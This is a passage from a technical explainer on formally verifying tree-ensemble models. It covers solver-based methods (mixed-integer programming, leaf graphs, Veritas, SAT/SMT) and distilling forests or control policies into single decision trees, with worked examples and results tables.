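Their method is easiest to follow for c = 1 and 101 features. Each of the remaining 99 trees tests x1 and x2 first and then uses one of the other 99 features as its own. The original vote needs 51 ones to win, while 99 trees need 50 "yes" votes. What each tree does next depends on x1 and x2:

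- If only one of them is 1, the other features must supply 50 ones. Each tree votes according to its own feature.
- If both are 1, the other features need to supply only 49 ones, so the forest needs an extra "yes" vote. The tree whose feature is the first zero in the list provides it.
- If both are 0, the other features must supply 51 ones, so the forest has to lose a vote. The tree whose feature is the last one in the list votes "no".

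Checking whether a tree's feature is the first zero or the last one requires testing other features, so the tree grows from a single test to on the order of n² nodes.

The method works well only when it removes few trees from the forest. If it halves the number of trees, the remaining trees become exponentially large in this construction, while the lower bound on their size stays roughly constant as n grows. The size actually required is somewhere between these bounds, and Akutsu and colleagues leave determining it as an open problem.

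Ordinary forests are harder to reduce because their votes come from whole trees instead of single features. To find the first tree that votes "no", the new trees would have to combine many old ones. Combining two trees with s_1 and s_2 nodes can produce a tree with about s_1 · s_2 nodes, so the size can grow exponentially with the number of trees combined.

Akutsu and colleagues therefore combine only K chosen trees and accept some errors. If each original tree has at most s nodes, their method can remove two trees from the forest and keep each new tree to a size on the order of s^(2K+11). For any distribution of inputs, the K trees can be chosen so that the new forest's prediction differs from the original's on at most 1/2^K of inputs.

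With K = 5, the two forests disagree on at most about 3% of inputs. Trees of depth 3 have up to 15 nodes, so the size limit is then 15^21, or about 5 × 10^24. This limit grows polynomially in s but is too large to be useful in practice. The new forest isn't equivalent to the original, so a proof about the new forest's outputs may not hold for the original. Nobody has yet shown whether an error-free reduction with trees of polynomial size exists for every forest.

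### Worst cases and trained forests

NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't mean that any particular forest is difficult to analyse. The forests in the proofs come from logical formulas, whereas a trained forest reflects patterns in its data. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles from common training methods may be easy to analyse in practice, and report acceptable running times from an integer-programming solver. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have sped up the best solvers of this kind by a factor of a thousand to a million since the early 2000s.

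The born-again experiments show how far trained forests can fall below the worst case. Many trees in these forests had fewer than the eight leaves that depth 3 allows. The limits in the table come from applying the formulas above to the average leaf counts. The last two columns give the number of leaves in the smallest equivalent trees, first on average and then across the ten forests for each dataset.

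| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Path combinations, at most | Cells, at most | Smallest tree, average | Smallest tree, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 61.1 | 73 million | 26 million | 890.1 | 321–1,717 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 2.0 million | 440,000 | 11.9 | 3–19 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 53.7 | 20 million | 3.0 million | 169.7 | 50–345 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 29 million | 1.4 million | 214.6 | 60–361 |

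The limit on cells is about 6,000 to 37,000 times the average size of the smallest tree. A higher limit also doesn't always mean larger trees. Seeds has a lower limit than Pima-Diabetes, but its smallest trees have more leaves. The size of the smallest tree also varied widely between forests trained on different parts of the same dataset, by a factor of more than five for Breast-Cancer.

These forests were small and used at most nine features, so the results may not extend to larger ones. When the features were 784 pixels, five trees of depth 10 already had too many path combinations (up to 2^50) for Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani to enumerate, because the trees seldom tested the same feature, much like those in the majority example.

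Faster solvers help when the search is the hard part, as in 3-SAT, but they can't shrink an equivalent tree that needs 10^29 leaves. If many features each contribute a little evidence and different trees rely on different features, the forest resembles the majority vote, and bounding its outputs directly may be practical even when converting it to a single tree is not.

Before starting an exact method, a developer can easily compute both the number of cells and the product of the trees' leaf counts. If either number is small, enumeration will finish quickly. If both are large, the forest may still have a small equivalent tree, but the developer can't tell from these numbers alone.

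## Can a forest be verified without building the single tree?

A forest can be verified without building the single tree. The tree describes the forest's output everywhere, but most checks need only one fact about that output, such as its minimum in a region. A direct search can skip any part of the input space that doesn't affect the answer. VoTE and silva do this by splitting boxes of inputs. Other tools translate the forest into linear constraints, a graph or a logical formula to use methods developed for other hard problems. All of these exact searches can take exponential time, but some give valid bounds even if stopped early.

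### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program minimizes or maximizes a sum under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues write a tree ensemble in this form. Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the test holds and 0 otherwise. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it, so the size of the program grows only in proportion to the size of the forest.

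The constraints make sure that the variables describe a possible input:

- Tests on the same feature must agree. An input with x1 ≤ 4 also has x1 ≤ 6, so the variable for the first test can't exceed the variable for the second.
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At each test, the sum of the leaf variables on the "yes" side is at most the test's variable p, and the sum on the "no" side is at most 1 − p. An input that passes the test therefore can't reach a leaf on the "no" side.

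In the example forest, let a, b and c be the variables for x1 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 6 and x2 ≤ 5. T1 returns 6(1 − a), T2 returns 6b and T3 returns 3(1 − c). Dividing the sum by 3 gives

f = 2(1 − a) + 2b + (1 − c), with a ≤ b.

The minimum is 2, for example with a = b = c = 1, and the maximum is 5, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The constraint a ≤ b rules out both infeasible path combinations. Without it, the solver could return a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which gives 0, the loose lower bound from interval addition.

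Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a valid but often loose bound. They then create two versions of the problem, one with a variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and solve each in the same way. They drop any version whose bound is no better than a solution already found.

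Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to find the nearest input with a different class by requiring the class to change and minimizing the distance. Along each feature, this distance depends only on which thresholds the new value lies between, so it can be written in terms of the test variables. Starting from x1 = 3.5 in the example, the distance is 0 to the left strip, 0.5 to the middle and 2.5 to the right, which equals 0.5(1 − a) + 2(1 − b). A user can also add constraints that exclude impossible inputs, for example by requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be 1.

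They tested the method on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. One model was a random forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22, and another had 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but it took smaller changes to fool them than to fool any of the linear models, neural networks and other classifiers in the comparison. The researchers then hardened a boosted model by training it on more than 11 million altered images. It withstood larger changes to a few pixels, but small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than they had fooled the original. It was also much harder to verify, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core computer.

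### A graph of overlapping leaves

Chen and colleagues represent the forest as a graph in which each leaf is a vertex and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. To check a region, the method first removes every leaf whose box lies outside it. A feasible path combination is a choice of one leaf per tree in which every two leaves are joined by an edge. Checking pairs is enough for boxes, as noted earlier.

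The graph for the example forest has six vertices and 11 edges. The zero leaves of T1 and T2 are the only two leaves from different trees with no edge between them, which excludes both infeasible combinations.

Listing all feasible combinations of leaves takes too long for a large forest, so the method works in small groups of trees. Within each group, it replaces every feasible combination with a single vertex that holds the shared box and the sum of the leaf values. It applies interval addition to the groups instead of the individual trees. Repeating the step on the groups tightens the bounds further, and the result is exact once all the trees are in one group. The user can stop after any step and keep the current bounds.

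Grouping T1 with T2 gives three vertices with sums of 6, 12 and 6. Adding T3, which returns 0 or 3, gives a total between 6 and 15, so the forest's range is exactly [2, 5]. Grouping T2 with T3 first would leave the range at [0, 5], because the contradiction is between T1 and T2. The method groups trees without first checking which ones contradict each other.

The experiments used boosted trees on nine public datasets. For each input, the method ran a ten-step binary search for the largest margin within which it could prove that the class stays the same. The table shows average times per input for some of the ensembles, with the mixed-integer program for comparison.

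| Dataset | Trees | Mixed-integer program | Grouping | Proved margin as a share of the exact one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
| covtype | 80 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 79% |
| webspam | 100 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 66% |
| MNIST | 200 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 100% |
| HIGGS | 300 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 81% |

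On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, grouping was more than 3,000 times as fast as the mixed-integer program. The comparison favors grouping, which found only a lower bound on the margin, while the program found the exact value. Stopping the solver after its first step, which allows fractional values, would not have been a good substitute for grouping, because that step still took 50 minutes per input on HIGGS and proved a bound only an eighth of the exact margin.

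Chen and colleagues also verified ensembles trained to account for small input changes. On MNIST, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the average exact margin rose from 0.011 to 0.264, and accuracy stayed at 98.0%.

### Best-first search in Veritas

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that much of the work in grouping goes into combinations that don't affect the bounds. Their tool, Veritas, chooses leaves one tree at a time and always extends the most promising partial selection. To find a minimum, it adds up the leaf values chosen so far and the smallest value each remaining tree can return within the current box. No completion of the selection can have a smaller sum.

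These are the choices Veritas considers when it looks for the minimum of the example forest:

| Leaf values chosen | Box | Sum so far | Least the other trees add | Total is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 = 0 | x1 ≤ 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| T1 = 6 | x1 > 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| T1 = 0, T2 = 6 | x1 ≤ 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| T1 = 0, T2 = 6, T3 = 0 | x1 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 5 | 6 | – | 6 |
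| T1 = 0, T2 = 6, T3 = 3 | x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 5 | 9 | – | 9 |

The bound rises from 0 to 6 as soon as Veritas splits on T1. Veritas then follows the left branch and reaches a complete choice with a sum of 6. The unexplored choice T1 = 6 can't give a lower sum, so the minimum output is 6 / 3 = 2. Veritas built only two of the six feasible combinations.

If the search runs out of time, the lowest total still on the list is a valid lower bound on the true minimum. Any complete choice gives an output that the forest can produce, so the true minimum can't be higher than that output. To find complete choices sooner, Veritas can multiply its estimate for the remaining trees by a number ε between 0 and 1, then raise ε step by step.

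Devos and colleagues state that when the search is for a maximum, the true maximum is at most 1/ε times the output found this way. This holds if no leaf value is negative, as in forests that average probabilities, but can fail for boosted trees with negative leaf values. Adding a constant to all the leaves of a tree would avoid the problem, but the guarantee would then apply to the shifted total.

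Veritas was compared with grouping on boosted trees. The MNIST test used 50 trees of depth 5 and 12,600 computed bounds. Veritas gave the tighter bound every time, and in 59% of cases it took less than a thousandth of the time to match grouping's best bound. The final robustness margins differed less, with Veritas giving a better margin in 15.5% of the binary searches and the same margin in the rest.

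In a harder experiment, the task was to find the highest output over randomly chosen regions within 30 seconds, for ensembles of 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8. Across four datasets, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as grouping. When it didn't, its upper and lower bounds were usually much closer together than grouping's. The bounds became looser as the ensembles had more and deeper trees.

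Veritas can also handle conditions that don't describe a box. For example, Devos and colleagues took a model that predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description, and asked which few extra words would raise the prediction most. For a video described by "epic" and "challenge", adding "album", "video" and "remix" raised the predicted views by almost five orders of magnitude. This result is better evidence of how the model behaves than of how to attract viewers.

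### Logic solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, so it can work with numbers such as leaf values and thresholds. To verify a property, one uses the solver to search for an input that violates it. In the example forest, no input gives f(x) < 2, which proves the lower bound of 2. A search for f(x) > 4 can return inputs such as (5, 8), which is a counterexample to the claim that f(x) ≤ 4.

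The thesis *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) presents the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, which uses a SAT solver to verify forests whose trees vote. Each test becomes a true-or-false variable, and clauses encode the order of the thresholds, link the tests to the trees' votes, count the votes and identify the winner. Since votes are whole numbers, the solver needs no arithmetic on decimal values. A forest that averages probabilities doesn't fit this encoding.

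When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a modern SAT solver adds a clause that excludes those choices from the rest of the search. Gisolfi expects this to rule out large groups of boxes that VoTE would have to visit separately. He found that the SAT method had the advantage on large forests and hard properties, though visiting the boxes may be faster for small forests. The SAT tool checked local robustness for 10,500 MNIST images, which was infeasible for VoTE, and for more than 100,000 samples from a study of radiation monitors that scan vehicles at ports of entry.

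Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used an SMT solver to test models against physical rules. Lateral spreading happens when the ground moves sideways during an earthquake towards a free face, which is an open slope such as a riverbank. The models predict where it will happen from groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and strength of shaking. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

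Kumar wrote each tree as a nested "if–then–else" expression and checked four rules:

- **Groundwater:** the model should not predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when shaking is weak (below 0.35 g).
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule should hold at least where the slope is below 0.1%.

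Two of the models were boosted ensembles and three were explainable boosting machines, which add up functions of one or two features each. Some models were trained with monotone constraints, which forced the score to move in only one direction as a given feature increased.

| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
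| Boosted trees, three features constrained | 69.3% | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Explainable boosting | 80.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Explainable boosting, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Explainable boosting, all features constrained | 67.2% | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Monotone constraints control the direction of an effect but not the level of the score, so they can't guarantee the groundwater rule. The last model narrowly broke it, giving spreading a probability of 50.3% at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the violations of the distance rule, because only four training sites lay in the region that rule covers.

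Most checks on the boosted model, which had 100 trees of depth 5, took less than 5 seconds. The shaking rule took 480 seconds for the constrained ensemble because it compares two inputs, so the solver needs two copies of the model. Kumar proved the rule faster by checking each tree separately, since if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, neither does their sum. Checking all 100 trees this way took 0.6 seconds. This shortcut is sound but incomplete, because an ensemble can satisfy the rule even if one of its trees does not, in which case a verifier has to run the full check.

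Kumar concludes that none of 33 model variants combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance. For most of these variants, however, compliance meant only following the shaking rule on 120 sampled profiles. None of the five models the solver checked satisfied all four rules.

The rounding problem described earlier matters more for proofs than for counterexamples. A user can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, as Kumar did, but can't confirm a proof this way.

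### Training forests that are easy to verify

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, change the forest instead of the verifier. They train "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change in a feature that the verifier has to allow for. Thresholds within the same tree can be closer.

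The reason is easiest to see in a voting version of the example, where each tree votes "yes" at its higher value and "no" at 0. At the input (5, 8), all three vote "yes". With k = 1.5, lowering x1 below 4 changes T1's vote, and raising it above 6 changes T2's. Only one of these changes can happen at a time, and T3's vote can't change, so the majority stays "yes" even though two of the three trees can be changed individually.

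The thresholds 4 and 6 are 2 apart, so the forest is large-spread only for k below 1. For such a k, no input is close enough to both thresholds for this conflict to arise. In any large-spread forest, a feature cannot cross thresholds from two different trees, so the changes that mislead separate trees involve different features and can be combined freely.

This makes the check simple. For each tree, a program uses the single-tree method described earlier to find the smallest change that produces a wrong vote. If every feature may shift by up to k at once, the forest is robust exactly when fewer than half of the trees can be made to vote wrongly. If the total change is limited instead, the program sorts the trees by the size of the change each one needs and adds up the smallest changes until those trees form a majority. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes time at most proportional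 to N + m log m.

The method relies on every tree having one vote. In a boosted ensemble, trees contribute different amounts to the score, so the trees whose outputs are easiest to change may not be the best ones to attack. The theorem also concerns small changes to an input and doesn't make it easy to find the output range over a large region.

Ordinary forests don't meet the spacing condition. In the ones Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees broke it, because different trees used similar thresholds on the same important features. Their training algorithm starts with several times as many trees as required, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and moves thresholds apart at random until the conflicts disappear. This can fail when the forest is large. To make failure less likely, they divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

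The spacing limits how many trees can share a useful feature. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, at most five trees can use it when k is 0.1, and at most 50 when k is 0.01. Moving thresholds away from the places that best separate the classes can also reduce accuracy. On four datasets with 254 to 784 features, Calzavara and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable and report that the forests were more robust than ordinary ones. Verification took seconds. The restriction would probably reduce accuracy more on a dataset with only a few strong features.

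### Beyond output ranges

Many properties compare the forest's outputs for two related inputs. Devos and colleagues check these properties by searching for the pair of inputs whose outputs differ most. To measure sensitivity to chosen features, for example, they search only pairs that differ in those features alone. In the example forest, the largest difference is 1 if only x2 can change and 2 if only x1 can change. Kumar cites a method by Varshney and colleagues that combines mixed-integer programming with an SMT solver and checks sensitivity in ensembles of up to 800 trees.

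Fairness checks often have the same form, with a sensitive attribute as the feature that changes. Gisolfi let marital status and sex change and listed all of one model's counterexamples, which showed the groups the model favoured. The quantitative method of Zhao and colleagues (2025) measures how much of the input space violates the fairness property. Suppose the example forest approves an application when its output is at least 3, and x2 is the sensitive attribute. In the left and right strips, which make up 80% of the square, moving x2 across 5 changes the decision, so the property fails there. In the middle strip the forest always approves. The 80% counts all parts of the square equally, so it isn't the share of real applicants affected.

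A glitch involves three inputs, because the output has to change and then change back. In the example forest with x2 = 2, raising x1 from 3.9 to 5 changes the output from 2 to 4, and raising x1 again to 6.1 changes it back to 2. A local robustness check would detect either jump, but it wouldn't distinguish this spike from an ordinary boundary where the output changes once. A search for glitches can distinguish them, but it has to track three inputs through the forest together.

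Tree ensembles can also control machines. Gisolfi tested some against safety rules for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These rules limit the advice in particular situations, so each check covers a single decision. Proving that no sequence of decisions ends in a collision is harder, because the verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft move and has to consider every situation that earlier decisions can lead to.

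Verification can also guide how a forest is used. In a clinical example, Gisolfi adjusted a tree ensemble's alarm threshold to minimize false alarms while ensuring that the ensemble would provably still raise an alarm whenever a safety rule required one.

### Direct search or conversion?

To answer a single question, searching the forest directly is usually better than building the single tree. Kumar's boosted model has 2,380 leaves and 2,280 tests on four features. The earlier formula allows up to about 10^11 cells for this model, and few neighbouring cells are likely to share a value because the trees add decimal scores. An equivalent tree could therefore be enormous, but the solver found violations of all four rules within a second each.

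Conversion becomes more attractive as the number of questions grows. If it takes C seconds, and each question takes c seconds on the tree and s seconds on the forest, converting saves time overall after C / (s − c) questions. Conversion is also more useful when the repeated questions are about large regions. Checking the robustness of thousands of test samples means thousands of questions, but each covers a small box that few leaves overlap, so direct search may handle all of them quickly.

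A small equivalent tree also lets a person see where the forest's output is high or low and follow a path to see why. A direct search returns a bound, a counterexample or a statement that no counterexample exists. SAT solvers can also produce a proof that a separate program can check, which is useful for certification but doesn't explain the forest to a person.

Direct methods generally need less memory at the start, because their encodings grow in proportion to the forest's size. But Veritas has to store its unfinished choices, and grouping has to store every feasible combination within a group, so both can run out of memory on hard problems. Grouping sometimes ran out in tests by Devos and colleagues, which had a 4-gigabyte limit. The bounds it had already found were still valid, whereas a half-finished conversion provides no bounds for the regions it hasn't reached.

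## How is a smaller, approximate tree distilled from a forest?

To distill a forest, a program runs the forest on a sample of inputs and fits a single tree to its predictions. The program doesn't have to work out which combinations of leaves from different trees one input can reach, and labeling each input takes only one ordinary prediction from the forest. A developer can therefore distill a forest that is far too large to convert exactly.

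### The basic procedure

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this approach "oracle coaching", with the forest as the oracle. It has five steps:

1. Draw a set of inputs.
2. Run the forest on each input and record its output as the label.
3. Fit a tree to the labelled inputs. The usual algorithm, CART, tries many tests at each node and keeps the one that leaves the labels on each side most alike. For numbers, it measures this by how much the test reduces their variance.
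4. Stop splitting at a limit on the depth, the number of leaves or the number of samples per leaf.
5. Draw fresh inputs, run both models on them, and count how often they agree. This share estimates the fidelity.

The forest always returns the same output for the same input, so its labels contain no noise. A developer can also generate as many labels as needed, whereas real outcomes such as diagnoses are scarce.

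Suppose CART distills the example forest from a very large uniform sample, using only the forest's own thresholds. The forest's outputs have a variance of 0.89. Splitting on x2 ≤ 5 reduces it by 0.25, while splitting on either x1 ≤ 4 or x1 ≤ 6 reduces it by about 0.11, so CART splits on x2 first. It then splits each half at both x1 thresholds, producing a six-leaf tree that reproduces the forest exactly.

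A size limit can prevent this even with unlimited samples. After the split on x2, each half has a variance of 0.64. The next cut removes only a sixth of that, because it separates one outer strip but leaves the ridge mixed with the other strip. The cut after that removes the rest. CART looks only one step ahead, so a rule that required each split to remove at least a fifth of the variance would stop at two leaves, with averages of 2.4 and 3.4, which the forest never returns.

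If no sampled point has x1 between 4 and 6, the result is the distilled tree described earlier, which tests only x2 ≤ 5 and returns 2 or 3. It matches the forest on 80% of uniform inputs but is 2 too low on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.8. The tree with the averages has a lower error, 0.64, but never matches the forest. For numerical outputs, a developer therefore has to decide whether exact agreement, the average error or the maximum deviation matters.

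The inputs in step 5 have to be new. The tree with one test has a fidelity of 100% on the sample that missed the ridge, but it would disagree with the forest on about 20 of 100 fresh uniform inputs. If the tree and the forest agree on all of m fresh inputs, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most about 3/m of inputs from the same distribution, or 0.1% for 3,000 inputs.

### Where the inputs come from

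Twenty uniform points all miss the ridge with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. In general, n points miss a region that holds a share p of the distribution with probability (1 − p)^n. To hit it with probability 1 − δ, one needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / p

points when p is small. For the ridge, 21 points give a 99% chance. For a cell that fills one ten-billionth of the input space, it takes 46 billion.

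The simplest source of inputs is the forest's training data. These inputs are realistic but limited in number, and every split divides them further. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so 1,000 training samples average less than one per leaf, and the lower splits each depend on only a few samples.

One way to get more points is to perturb the training data, for example by adding small random shifts to each sample or replacing some of its feature values with values from other samples. The new points cover the area around the data, but some can be impossible, such as a patient whose age and medical history contradict each other. Sampling from a distribution fitted to the data can produce unlimited points and preserve some of the links between features, but it still produces few points in regions where the distribution assigns low probability, even if real inputs are common there.

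A program can also draw new points within each node, so that the number of points there doesn't depend on the node's depth. In the example, 20 uniform points leave the lower middle cell empty 12% of the time, even though they seldom miss the whole ridge. If the program first splits on x2 and then draws 20 new points in the lower half, the chance of leaving that cell empty falls to 1.2%.

For a forest, the thresholds can also help find narrow regions. Suppose the program picks one of the three intervals of x1 with equal probability, then draws a value inside it. The ridge now receives a third of the points instead of a fifth, and all 20 points miss it only 0.03% of the time. The sample no longer resembles real inputs, but output bounds have to cover rare inputs as well as common ones.

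### Drawing points until a split is stable

Two samples labeled by the same forest can produce different trees, because two candidate splits may be almost equally good and the choice between them then depends on the sample. Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, address this by treating each split as a statistical test. Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, describe the method as using the forest to label artificial samples, which stabilize the splits of a single tree.

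At each node, the method draws points that reach the node, labels them with the forest and compares the candidate splits. The measured advantage of the best split over a rival varies from sample to sample, with a standard error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of points drawn. If the advantage is too small compared with this error, the method draws more points. It settles on the split once another sample of the same size would very probably lead to the same choice.

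At the root of the example forest, x2 ≤ 5 removes 0.143 more variance than either test on x1. When this difference is estimated from n uniformly drawn points, its standard error is about 0.83/√n. By a normal approximation, about 130 points are enough for x2 ≤ 5 to rank above both x1 tests with at least 95% probability. With 20 points, it would rank below each of them about one time in five.

At the next level, x1 ≤ 4 and x1 ≤ 6 remove exactly the same amount, so sampling more points can't show that one is better. The method therefore needs a cap on the sample size and a fixed rule for ties. The order hardly matters here, because making both cuts gives the same outputs in either order.

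Zhou and Hooker tested the approach on simulated and real data. One application was medical questionnaires, which a single tree can shorten by choosing each question based on the answers so far. Stability makes such a tree easier to trust, but a stable tree may not match the forest's predictions. For example, a tree with one leaf is perfectly stable but gives every input the same prediction. According to Boix-Adserà's *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), later studies by Hooker and others found that it takes a significant amount of data to obtain the same tree consistently.

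### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, also draw new points at each node, but from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. The features are independent within each component, so the program can easily sample inside a node's box without generating points elsewhere and discarding them. It picks a component in proportion to its probability inside the box, then draws each feature separately from the part of its bell curve that lies between the box's sides.

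The program labels these points with the original model and finds the best split for every current leaf. It then expands the leaf whose split gives the largest improvement, weighted by the probability that an input from the fitted distribution reaches that leaf. It repeats this until the tree has the chosen number of nodes.

As the number of points per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build if it could compute every improvement exactly, as if from unlimited samples. For any small ε and δ, with enough points per node, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs with probability 1 − δ.

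The proof assumes that each node has a unique best split, which the tie in the example violates. The theorem also compares two trees of the same limited size, rather than the extracted tree with the forest. With a limit of two leaves, unlimited sampling of the example forest still yields the tree that returns 2.4 and 3.4.

The experiments included a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes and a controller for cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The extracted trees were more accurate than those from several other methods, and in a user study they were at least as easy to interpret. One tree revealed a problem in how the forest used its data, which a physician helped confirm.

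### VIPER and control policies

A control policy chooses an action for each state of a system. Distilling one into a tree is harder than distilling an ordinary classifier because the tree's mistakes affect which inputs come next. If the tree is trained only on states that the original policy visits, one wrong action can lead to a state absent from its training data, where more mistakes are likely. To address this, an existing method called DAgger runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the original policy's actions, and retrains on all the data collected so far.

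In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAgger to give more weight to states where a mistake is costly. Their algorithm, VIPER, distills a neural network. For each state it computes

weight(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a),

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The weight is near zero where any action will do and large where the worst action would lose the game. VIPER draws states from its collected data in proportion to their weights, fits a tree with CART, and repeats. At the end it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

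"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves that a general form of VIPER loses less reward over a long task than DAgger's guarantee allows, provided the student model makes few errors on critical states. The proof needs a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover VIPER's trees and VIPER remains a heuristic.

The main experiment used the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The network played from images, while the trees used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. VIPER ran for 80 rounds and recorded ten games in each. The table shows the smallest tree that reached a given score.

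| Score | Nodes, VIPER | Nodes, DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's tree needed six times as many nodes to play perfectly as it did to score 20, one point below perfect. Smaller trees were also faster to verify. Finding the largest robust margin around a state took just under 3 seconds on VIPER's perfect tree and 36 to 40 seconds on DAgger's. On a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and timed out on a fifth after an hour. VIPER's tree was not distilled from that network, so this compares two kinds of model, not a tree and the network it came from.

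In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that scored the maximum in all test games. Bastani and colleagues then used an SMT solver to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. Distillation had introduced this fault, which the original network didn't have and the test games hadn't revealed. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer removed the fault, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under 5 seconds.

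For cart-pole, a three-node tree with a single test was enough for a perfect score. The proof that it keeps the pole up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Harder control tasks need larger trees. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

These trees were meant to replace the networks, so proofs about the trees applied directly to the system in use. They would not apply directly if the original model stayed in service. VIPER needs only the chosen actions and their values, so it could also distill a forest that estimates the value of each action.

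More recent work shows how much a small tree can depend on its labels. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distilled a neural policy that switches connections in a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves and depth 18. The tree chose the policy's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of the policy's top three in 99.9%. A random forest with 190,628 nodes, trained on the same labels, matched the top action in only 63.3%. This is probably because each state's three labels were drawn at random from the policy's action probabilities, and the forest partly averaged over conflicting labels. Labels taken from a fixed forest don't conflict in this way.

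### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà gives distillation a formal definition modelled on PAC learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The algorithm receives the original model f and n random inputs from an unknown distribution, and returns a model g from a chosen class, such as trees with at most 100 leaves. The error of g is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), which is one minus its fidelity. The algorithm succeeds for ε and δ if, for every f in its source class and every distribution,

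P( error of g ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

ε limits how often the models may disagree, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a worse result. On uniform inputs, the one-test tree from the example has an error of exactly 0.2, so it satisfies the condition for ε = 0.2 but for nothing smaller.

In ordinary PAC learning, the algorithm is given only the labels of the sampled inputs. In PAC-distillation, it is given f itself and can inspect f's weights or thresholds. This makes the task easier, since the algorithm can always use f only to label the inputs.

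If every model in the source class has arbitrarily close matches in the target class, and both classes are countable, then on the order of

log(1/δ) / ε

samples are enough, however complex the two classes are. The formula has the same form as the number of points needed to hit a region with a share ε of the inputs. With ε and δ both at 1%, it gives about 460, leaving out a constant factor. The theorem doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

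Every forest has an equivalent tree, which merging can find without samples if the tree may be of any size. Samples matter when the tree has a size limit that may prevent it from matching the forest. Boix-Adserà calls this case agnostic distillation and asks for an error within ε of the best that the target class allows. In the example, no tree with four leaves can agree with the forest on more than 90% of uniform inputs, so an agnostic algorithm limited to four leaves would have to come within ε of that. Agnostic distillation can take far more samples, and for some target classes no finite number is enough.

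Finding a small tree quickly is a separate difficulty. If the algorithm can only run the original model on inputs of its choice, distilling a network into a small tree is NP-hard even when the network computes exactly such a tree. Boix-Adserà gets around this by looking inside the network, under two assumptions:

- The network already computes some decision tree with s nodes and depth r, on features that are 0 or 1.
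- For every path from the root of that tree, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations equals 1 if the input follows the path and 0 otherwise. The weights must not be too large.

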